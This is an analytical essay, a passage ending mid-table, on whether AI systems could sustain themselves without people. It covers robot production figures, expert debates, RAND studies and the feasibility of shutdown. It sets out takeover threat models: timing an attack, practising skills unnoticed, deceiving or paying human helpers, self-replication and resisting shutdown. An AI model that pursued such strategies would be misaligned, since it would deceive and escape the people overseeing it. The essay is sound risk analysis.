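Production of humanoid robots is growing fast, though estimates differ. The market research firm Counterpoint (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its count for the first nine months passed 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 in the first half. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry committee's first-half figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The counters may define "humanoid" differently, since some of these robots have arms but roll on wheels. They agree that nearly all of the robots are Chinese. In 2025, the American makers Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to Fortune (2026).

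Few of the robots work in factories or warehouses. Of the shipments that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, about 19 percent to customer service and guidance, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore took about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the share for "industrial and commercial applications" at over 70 percent, but that category may include robots that perform for a fee. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places.

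The robots that work in factories do narrow jobs, with varied results. The table draws on Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and AutoPro's *Cái kết bất ngờ khi thử nghiệm 15 robot hình người* (2026). Most of the figures come from the companies involved.

| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Fitting nuts at Xiaomi's car plant | 98% success, 1% behind people |
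| Sorting console covers and folding bins at the same plant | 90% success |
| Separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% success |
| Tasks at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 in eight hours without an error |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds each, against about 18 for a worker |
| Work at a car-parts plant in Zhejiang, with 15 robots | 2.7 times slower than people |

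At the pace of the electronics trial, a success rate of 98 percent would still leave people about 46 failures to deal with per shift. Lou Lingtong, who runs the company behind the fabric robots, told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people. He expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving the robots in single processes, and to begin using them across several coordinated tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. BMW is running field tests at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, but experts warn that such robots may not bring the promised efficiency gains, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

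Technicians still do most repairs in the data centers that AI runs on. For the factories that make its chips, nobody appears to have published a breakdown of which tasks people do and which machines do.

The price of humanoid robots is no longer the main obstacle. Smart Analytics Global forecasts nearly 60,000 robots and about $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026, or roughly $27,000 per robot (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). The cost per hour of work depends on how long the robot lasts. A robot that ran day and night for a week and then failed for good would cost $160 an hour, while one that lasted 25,000 hours, about five years of long shifts, would cost a little over $1 an hour before power and repairs. No one seems to have published a measured working life for a humanoid robot, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range. Li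 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says the industry's next test is whether its robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

### How long it would take to build enough robots

If production doubles at a steady pace, the time it takes to reach a target is

time = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current production)

Going from 10,000 to 100 million robots a year takes 13.3 doublings, or 10.7 if we start from the 60,000 expected for 2026. The target of 100 million a year is slightly more than the number of cars and trucks the world makes annually.

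| Doubling time | From 10,000 a year | From 60,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 2 years | 26.6 years | 21.4 years |

Robot shipments have recently doubled about every six months, which matches the top row. Smart Analytics Global counted about 5,100 in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026. Forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 robots a year by 2030, with growth of nearly 95 percent a year, or doubling in just over a year. Smart Analytics Global expects about 500,000, which implies doubling every 16 months. To reach 100 million a year by early 2036, when Cotra's ten years end, production would have to double about every ten months, which is slower than the recent pace but faster than either forecast.

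A small industry can grow quickly because it needs only a small share of the available motors and workers. An industry that makes 100 million robots a year couldn't grow this way, because it would be about as large as the car industry. Kokotajlo argues that a company with a superintelligent AI and a great deal of money could buy car factories and convert them, much as governments converted factories in wartime, since cars and robots probably need similar parts and materials. Robots would then build more factories. He thinks an automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass does, and perhaps every few hours, because algae do. These examples show that physics allows very fast growth, but they are weak evidence of how fast a robot economy could grow. Grass assembles itself from air, water and soil, while a robot needs thousands of parts from different factories.

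Nobody knows how many robots AI systems would need to sustain themselves, either. The figure of 100 million assumes something like the present world economy, but Byrnes's scenario of an AI that scavenges solar panels starts with two robots. Each tenfold cut in the number required means 3.3 fewer doublings of production, which saves more than three years if production doubles annually.

Breakdowns could invalidate the extrapolation, because shipment figures count the robots that leave the factory, not the ones that still work. If factories make P robots a year and each lasts T years, the working fleet levels off at P × T. At 100 million robots a year, a working life of ten years would give a fleet of a billion. A working life of one week would give fewer than 2 million, cancelling about nine doublings of growth. Lee illustrated this problem with a robot that has to go back to the factory every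 week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

Repairs extend a robot's life but take labor. Suppose each hour a robot works creates six minutes of repair work for a skilled person. If robots did the repairs and were 2.7 times slower than people, like the robots in Zhejiang, 27 percent of the fleet would be busy repairing robots. If each hour of work created 22 minutes of repairs, the whole fleet would be needed for repairs. This problem is hard to see today because a company with human technicians can run unreliable robots at a profit.

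### Tacit knowledge, profit and the last one percent

Even with enough good robots, AI systems would need to know how to do every job. Lee gave the example of a chip industry that loses all its workers. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on the workers' tacit knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. Cotra also said that future AI may be so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

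The first reply is stronger. In reality, the teachers would be at work for years while AI systems watched, asked questions and practiced, whereas Lee's example removes them overnight. Trial and error is slower in this industry than in most, since a wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced chip factory. Even a very intelligent AI system that changed a setting near the start might wait that long to learn whether the finished chips worked.

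Cotra's first reply depends on automation being profitable, and Lee was not sure that it would be in chip factories. If a factory ran no faster without people, its owner would save only some salaries. Cotra thinks the main gain would come from building more factories. TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects, and Collier added that the United States lacks workers with the right training. Lee agreed that more factories would be very profitable, but wondered whether robots would solve the problem if the scarce resource is expertise that nobody has written down.

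Companies seeking profit could also automate most of the work and then stop. In Lee's view, a simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, if a person carries the parts to it. Companies would automate 95 to 99 percent of a job this way, hire people for the rest, and then expand the whole system. If machines took over 99 percent of the labor of making each chip, but the world made a hundred times as many chips, the industry would employ as many people as before.

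For this reason, Lee thinks humanoid robots are the thing to watch. If robotics improves quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still fill gaps that machines cannot. Cotra would count any automation that reduces the human share of the work. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the many odd jobs in mining, construction and maintenance at about the same time, much as chatbots picked up coding, essay writing and history together from very broad training.

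Companies have no commercial reason to automate jobs that people do more cheaply, and Cotra's definition does not require them to. If a plague killed everyone, cost would no longer matter, and AI systems could move robots from theme parks and car plants to mines and power lines, as long as enough of the robots were able to do the work. There could be enough general-purpose robots for this while people still held millions of jobs, but robots bolted to the floor would not be enough even if they had been doing 99 percent of the work.

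### Getting by with fewer people

Cotra calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and thinks some weaker milestones will matter more for policy. She asked Lee about a scenario in which a thousand unskilled people keep an AI population running, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. He thought AI could direct a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

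Cotra then explained that she meant a world where millions of robots do most of the physical work and a few thousand people do the rest. Lee still said no, because the remaining tasks are spread over too many places. If a thousand bodies were enough, he added, the AI would not need people, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

The training these people need may fall much sooner than the number of people needed. Kokotajlo expects that AI systems will at first hire millions of people who know nothing about construction and coach them through their phones, telling them where each part goes. AI systems would then depend on anyone willing to follow instructions, a group of billions, rather than on a few hundred thousand specialists at companies such as ASML and TSMC.

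Cotra warns that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. She also expects a period in which robots do nearly everything, people do a few tasks, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable, because the only conclusive test would be to take them away.

### Machines that are not robots

Cotra thinks AI systems far more intelligent than people might skip the humanoid robot stage by directing humans and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines. These machines might copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and might eventually run the AI's own computations. AI systems that had them would no longer need the mines, chip factories and shipping routes that make the present supply chain hard to automate.

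Bacteria show that self-copying machines of this size are possible. No one has made an artificial one that can run a computer program of any size, and it is unclear how an AI would get from bacteria to such a machine. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to replace human bodies, but he thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident that this path is very unlikely. There are no production figures to extrapolate, as there are for humanoid robots, so her forecast depends partly on how much more inventive than people she expects AI to become. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI could do decades of laboratory work in a year has reason to expect self-sufficiency early, regardless of how quickly robot hands improve.

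### Rules for robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at the research organization RAND, 2025) describes a danger that would arrive well before AI and robots could maintain themselves. Homes, roads and factories may fill up with capable robots that people bought for ordinary reasons. A hostile state or a misaligned AI could then be "one software update or hack away" from controlling them. If Cotra is right that robots are held back mainly by their software, this danger could emerge suddenly, because the hardware would already be in place when better software arrived. People might also struggle to recover from such an attack if robots had taken over infrastructure repair, because there might be too few trained workers left to do it.

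Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never handles objects should have no hands, and one that does simple work should not carry a computer powerful enough to run a general AI model. Their sample rules would also forbid general AI in the systems that control mobile robots, allow software updates only over a wired connection at authorized charging stations, and require a secure channel for authorized people to take over. They suggest governments could ban fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials if the benefits do not justify the risk.

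A preference for specialized robots would limit hijacking and also preserve the gaps between machines that, on Lee's account, keep people necessary. But those gaps cost money, and Vermeer and colleagues admit that few restrictions, if any, come without an economic cost. Enforcement would also be difficult, since builders could comply with a ban's wording while evading its purpose, and inspectors might face millions of robots. Vermeer and colleagues want the United States to start now, while designs are still cheap to change. American rules would reach only a small part of the humanoid market, however. According to Smart Analytics Global, Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought more than 85 percent.

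## Whether needing people would restrain an AI system

An AI system that needs people has a reason to keep some of them alive and working, but this does not mean those people control it.

### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

The research group AI Impacts argues that AI systems' dependence on people would protect human lives, at least for a time. The group was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn of extinction by AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI might look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose such a conflict. An AI with long-term goals that killed the people who supply its power, repairs and chips would wreck its own supply chain and so fail to achieve those goals.

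AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but says it could not be confident of that without trying. Most people have hands that could do any job in a chip factory, but they would still have to learn the job, and so would an AI with excellent robot hands. An AI that killed everyone before learning these jobs would be risking its future on untested skills.

One reader of the essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI) replies that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence already, or would at least foresee the problem. Other critics say that an AI would urgently need electricity, but would not need to be able to make chips when it attacked, since it could use stockpiles as long as it had good reason to think it could make more later.

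Waiting is also risky, because people might discover the AI's aims or build a rival system. Let p be the chance that the AI achieves its goals if it kills everyone now, and q the chance that it achieves them if it waits until it can support itself. An AI that cared only about those goals would attack if p were greater than q. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think p is low, but q could be low too. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might accept a p of 20 percent. For the systems of December 2026, which could not restore their own power, p is close to zero. The argument is therefore sound today, but it weakens as machines learn to do more jobs.

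### Practicing in secret or in public

An AI could lower the risk by practicing before it attacked, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice. It seems much easier to find out whether a superintelligent AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to find out whether it is lying about its aims, which seems very hard. Cotra takes some comfort from the same idea. She writes that a model attempting a takeover in the near future would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of that.

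Watching for practice works against an AI that has to learn these skills in secret. But if automation is as profitable as Cotra expects, chipmakers and power companies will pay developers to teach their AI systems the same skills, and nobody will treat the training as a warning. People would see that an AI could run a chip factory, but they would still have to judge whether it was safe to let it. That depends on the AI's aims, which AI Impacts considers the hard thing to check. Watching for practice is most useful while few companies have a commercial reason to let AI systems run factories and power plants.

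### Recruiting the workers

Perhaps an AI could persuade or enslave the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this is possible but difficult, and much harder than winning over a small group, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold different political views.

However, most of these people would help the AI without any persuasion. A technician who repairs a power line serves every customer on it, including any data center, and keeps doing so until given a reason to stop. Anyone who wants the technicians to strike therefore has most of the persuading to do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that an AI would need a physical presence to have effective control, because people already do plenty of things for others they have never met. Live Science's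 *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* notes sarcastically that hordes of people already spend their waking hours building server farms, expanding power supplies and mining rare earths.

These people currently answer to human employers, who could give them different orders. An AI would have to control the employers, deceive them or avoid alarming them. That is still a real obstacle, but it involves far fewer people than AI Impacts supposes.

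### An AI that doesn't mind dying

Dependence can deter an AI only if the AI cares what happens to itself or its plans. AI Impacts says that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone, so there would be much less reason to fear extinction. It acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the same.

Amodei suggests that an AI might become destructive without a sensible plan for gaining power. It might decide that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players, or develop a personality that would count as psychotic or paranoid in a human. Amodei regards such outcomes as possible rather than likely. An AI could become destructive in these ways without considering whether it needs people to repair the power plants.

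An AI might also fail to realize that it needs people. Another reader of the AI Impacts essay imagines a fairly weak system that acts out the role of an evil machine, gains control of a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, and causes a disaster. It later finds that it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but nobody is there to answer. A system this shortsighted would probably fail to kill everyone, but it could kill a great many people before its own power ran out.

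### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND work on robots, also led a 2025 study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

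The team examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered disease.** They could not tell whether extinction was likely, and they could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
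- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** Gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, but according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they also found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

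The need for maintenance strengthens the argument from dependence in one respect, because even a suicidal AI might need to last long enough to kill everyone. AI Impacts' reasoning applies only to an AI that wants to survive. According to the study, so many people would die in the disease scenario that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" while isolated groups were still alive, so the AI would break down before it could kill them.

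The requirement fits the climate scenario less well. Vermeer says the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the heating would continue after the AI had stopped working. The Sociable's account of the study lists large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction as the minimum capabilities for this scenario, but not the ability to run without people. An AI would still need people or machines to make the gases, so dependence would matter before the attack but much less afterward.

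### Control first, extinction later

Critics of the RAND study object that it covers only three methods, all already known, and that a superintelligent AI might find others. This is fair but hard to test, since nobody can estimate the odds of a method they can't describe. A better objection is that the study examines only whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist and hide. An AI that took control first could decide later whether to kill people, and would have no time limit.

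Taking control can require very little killing. The critics cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands surrendered. They calculate that this was about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people. Their figure omits other Dutch deaths in the five days of fighting, but the total was still under 0.1 percent. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already occupied much of their country, and an AI has no army yet. Even so, the example shows that defeating a society can take far fewer deaths than exterminating it.

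As long as an AI needed people, it would gain by cooperating with them. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases an optimistic argument on this. People dominate the physical world, work for money or ideology, and willingly build infrastructure for any AI they find useful. An AI that wanted to become independent would therefore do best by being helpful. Becoming independent would also take time, and other AI systems would appear in the meantime, some of which might defend people.

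One reader of the essay replied that people could simply "spend a while disempowered before dying". Another said that a hostile AI would repeatedly assess whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop holding back. Uber depended on human drivers for all its income when it started developing driverless cars, and the drivers kept working for it. If friendly and hostile AI systems would both cooperate while they needed people, their cooperation is not evidence of what they would do afterward. Other AI systems would give people some protection, but any that defended people only out of need would lose that motive at about the same time.

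Some writers expect AI systems to stop needing people entirely. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. It notes that human-AI chess teams now do worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. Both examples involve mental work, so they are weak evidence about when machines will be able to repair a cable in a crawl space. But they suggest that once machines can do a job well, keeping a person involved out of habit may make the result worse.

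### Rulers and their subjects

Dictators depend on other people far more obviously than AI systems do. They cannot grow all their own food, guard every building or run the railways, yet many have ruled for decades. Byrnes gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who gained dictatorial control of Russia without superhuman intelligence. Skeptics say that if people catch an AI trying to gain power by bad means, they will shut it down. Byrnes replies that people could equally have said they would jail Stalin if they caught him doing the same, and that this did not happen.

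The critic who had debated the solar-powered AI with Byrnes answered that Stalin had advantages. Stalin already held a powerful post as General Secretary of the Communist Party, was willing to wait a long time, and made alliances that he later broke. He also took over an existing state, so he did not have to create an economy from nothing. The critic expects a successful AI takeover, if one happens, to look much like this. His answer is a good objection to stories in which an AI takes over overnight, but it gives people no reason to think that a patient AI's need for them would protect them.

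Stalin's subjects could have brought him down by refusing to work, but each had reasons not to. If a ruler needs a million workers and one refuses, the ruler loses almost nothing, while the worker loses a wage and perhaps their life. Refusing makes sense only for someone who expects many others to refuse too, and a ruler can make it hard to find out whether they will by punishing people who discuss it. The critic adds that most successful coups are won by getting everybody to expect that everybody else will obey one group, so that people then obey it, rather than by winning a battle.

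Collective refusal sometimes works. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of a new German government. The elected government fled and, with the trade unions, called a general strike. Millions of people stopped work, Berlin lost most of its power, water and transport, and many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days. The strikers had unions to organize them, a rival government to obey and an opponent who had not yet established himself.

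The Dutch had less success under occupation. In February 1941, German forces crushed a strike in and around Amsterdam within days. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike at the request of the Dutch government in London. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed most and blocked food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks. This contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people. The Germans depended on Dutch railway workers but could replace enough of them, and the Dutch public needed the trains even more than the Germans did.

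An AI ruler would need a constant supply of electricity, whereas a human dictator can survive a blackout. But dictators have to trust guards and generals who might overthrow them, while an AI could give many of those jobs to copies of itself. It might also rule in secret, in which case people would not know to strike against it.

### Whether people would accept an AI's orders

Cotra says AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures.

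In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems without bodies might get people to work for them. They could pay, deceive or threaten people, or promise them better treatment once AI was in charge. Karnofsky assumes the AI systems are no more intelligent than people but very numerous. Using an earlier model of Cotra's, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies could earn money through research or trading and give it to human allies, who would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see property that legally belonged to people. Karnofsky calls this speculative, and it starts from the large assumption that the copies are all hostile and work together.

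Lee hoped that people would refuse to take orders from AI through an earpiece, but the debate between Cotra and Lee did not pursue this. People already accept something similar at work. Workers in many warehouses get instructions from a computer through a headset about which shelf to go to and how many items to pick, and ride-hailing drivers go where an app sends them. They accept these orders because they are paid and the orders seem harmless. They can also quit, and the companies answer to courts and governments. Lee's doubt that people would obey is more convincing for a regime that openly abolished those protections than for one that kept them in name and paid people on time.

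### How many people would have to refuse

Dependence gives people bargaining power only if enough of them can withhold their work together. Suppose that N people are able to do a certain kind of work and an AI needs K of them. The work stops only if more than N − K people refuse, which as a share of the whole group is

share that must refuse = 1 − K/N

The table gives illustrative cases. Three billion is a rough figure for how many people could do manual work if an AI told them what to do.

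| Situation | Needed (K) | Able to do it (N) | Share that must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at one large chipmaker | 60,000 | 80,000 | 25% |
| Trained workers throughout the supply chain | 30 million | 60 million | 50% |
| The same jobs, with AI coaching untrained people | 30 million | 3 billion | 99% |
| Robots do nearly everything | 10,000 | 3 billion | All but 1 in 300,000 |

Workers' bargaining power can therefore collapse before robots replace anyone. Between the second and third rows, the AI needs as many workers as before but can choose them from a group fifty times as large. Kokotajlo predicts that AI systems will coach construction workers by phone, which would have this effect. In the last row, a strike that almost everyone joined would still fail, because the AI could find 10,000 people who were greedy, frightened or sincerely on its side.

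The formula treats workers as interchangeable, which understates the power of people at bottlenecks. In Lee's example of a mine in Chile, the AI needs someone at that particular mine. If a supply chain has 100 irreplaceable sites, each with an independent 99 percent chance of staying open, the chance that they all stay open is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. This is the strongest argument for AI Impacts' view that an AI would struggle to secure everyone it needed.

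But the sites would not be independent if the same wages or threats kept all of them working. Strikes at the most specialized bottlenecks would also take a long time to have an effect. If the workers at ASML or TSMC walked out, most existing AI chips would keep running for years, and the AI could use that time to find or train replacement workers. A strike at power plants would have an effect within days, but it would also cut off hospitals and homes, as the Dutch railway strike cut off food. The most useful strikers would be those who could cut off the AI without cutting off everyone else, such as its data center technicians. There are relatively few of them, so they could organize more easily, but an AI could also bribe or replace them more easily.

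Rulers have also usually needed soldiers, and regimes have often fallen when soldiers refused to shoot. Cotra describes a stage well after the first self-sufficient AI, when every country relies entirely on an automated military and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. But armies might automate before mines and power lines do. An AI could then still need millions of human workers without needing human soldiers to keep them at work.

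### What dependence protects

Dependence on people makes sudden human extinction much harder. An AI that planned ahead would avoid causing it until machines could replace people, and one that didn't would probably break down before it had killed everyone. The exceptions are harms that continue without the AI, such as a lasting change to the climate. Dependence protects the species better than it protects individuals. If Cotra is right that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, those systems directly need less than 1 percent of humanity, plus whoever feeds and cares for those workers.

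If a takeover leaves people alive, AI systems' dependence on them affects the method more than the chance of success. It favors persuasion, payment and waiting over violence, and it gives people a real chance to resist if they recognize the takeover early and can organize. In gradual disempowerment, people keep supplying electricity and repairs because it is their job and nobody tells them to stop. They have the most bargaining power while AI systems still need many skilled workers, but the reason to use it is least obvious during that period.

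## Whether people could and would switch AI off

Workers who wanted to stop an AI system by striking would have to organize in large numbers, but the owner of a data center can stop every computer in it with a single order. The off switch therefore looks like a much simpler safeguard than a strike, though how simple depends on what has to be shut down.

### Three kinds of shutdown

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | How |
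|---|---|---|
| One service, such as a chatbot or a customer's AI agent | The company that runs it, or the customer | Close accounts, withdraw passwords, take servers offline |
| All of one company's models | The company, the cloud firms that rent it computers, or a government with power over them | Stop the models on every server, or cut power to the data centers |
| Copies on many other people's machines | Nobody acting alone | Find and erase each copy, or cut off the networks and power that the copies use |

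AI companies routinely stop individual services when they retire old models or block abusive customers. Stopping all of a company's models would take more work because they run in many data centers and several countries, but the company knows where they are. Once copies have left the company's control, nobody knows where all of them are. Such copies already exist because some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall. An AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers would create the same problem, and it might also keep moving.

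The law mostly deals with models that a company still controls. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A model that lost access could still run elsewhere. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but it covered only the copies under their control, and the governor vetoed it. The US president can close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, under a law Congress passed long before modern AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Takeover Not Required* says it is not at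 all clear what would happen if the president ordered every AI lab to shut down tomorrow.

### What makes a system hard to stop

Six properties can make a system hard to stop, whether or not it involves computers. A system may need only one of them.

| Property | Familiar example | How AI could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A flash flood | It gains power faster than people can react |
| Going unnoticed | A disease that spreads before symptoms appear | People miss its growing power or its harmful aims |
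| Redundancy | A website that runs on many servers | Other machines take over when one fails |
| Dependence | A bank that is "too big to fail" | Turning it off harms people who rely on it |
| Defense | An army, or a company's lawyers | It uses hacking, persuasion, weapons or legal protection |
| Replication | An invasive species | It copies itself onto new computers |

Companies create redundancy and dependence for ordinary commercial reasons. Engineers consider it a serious flaw if the failure of one part would stop a service, and they plan for someone switching off some of the machines. Customers then build their work around a service that hardly ever fails. Neither step requires an AI system to have goals of its own. Defense and replication are more likely to come from an AI system that acts on its own behalf, or from people who misuse one.

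Dependence on AI will probably become an obstacle to switching it off before the other obstacles do. This dependence can be emotional as well as economic, and people who regard an AI system as a friend or partner may fight to keep it running. Dependence also divides people over whether to turn a system off, since those who want a shutdown may not be the ones who would lose by it.

### RAND's options of last resort

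Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, also wrote *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do.

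The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion would create high voltages in wires, which can destroy the electronics attached to them. A weapon would have to explode less than 100 kilometers up to produce the strongest pulse on the ground, and the pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

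Many computers might survive even the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may offer similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to power lines than to computers, and people need those lines as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

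Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would not erase them. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States.
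- **Names.** Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all 13 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored records expired. A capable AI could simply use the numbers.
- **Cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, and large companies have private connections that bypass them.

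The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI programs. One type would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. Another would search for the hostile AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options. The search programs could use whole data centers, while the hostile AI would have to run on whatever computers it could find. But nobody has built such tools, and a program independent enough to defeat the hostile AI might itself escape human control.

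Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan joint responses and focus on preventing such a crisis. This is a sound argument against waiting until an AI has spread, but not a reason to think today's strongest models are hard to stop, since they still need large data centers that are easy to find. A stolen copy on servers rented under a false name would be harder to find, though the cloud company could turn it off once it found out. Shutdown would become much harder if dangerous models could run on small computers.

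### An exercise with a simulated National Security Council

RAND has also had people rehearse such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025, each with 11 to 14 players. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

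In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, which took place a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories.

Players in every run questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of the machines at risk. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, what harm the shutdown would do, or how to coordinate with all the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate the machines. Some players suggested that machines would need physical off switches, since hackers might have taken over the software. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil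 rights.

The right response also depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw little chance of both deterring China and getting its help, but they identified some steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

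The exercise is weak evidence about whether a shutdown would work, because its designers decided how far the AI had spread and nobody tested a real off switch. It is better evidence about how prepared the country was. Seven of the players were current or former top government officials, and Smith and colleagues report that participants thought the country had neither a plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

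### When a shutdown is worth its cost

People who are able to shut an AI system down may still decide not to. Let C be the cost of the shutdown, H the harm that the system might do, and p the probability that the shutdown would prevent that harm. The shutdown costs C for certain and prevents harm worth pH on average, so it pays only if

pH > C, or p > C/H

The probability p combines the chance that the danger is real with the chance that the shutdown would work. If a shutdown has an even chance of working, people need to be twice as sure of the danger before it is worth trying.

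As people rely more on AI, C rises, and they need more proof before switching AI off. The table gives invented figures for turning off all AI for a month to prevent a $10 trillion disaster.

| What people use AI for | Cost of the shutdown (C) | Shutdown pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly convenience | $50 billion | 0.5% |
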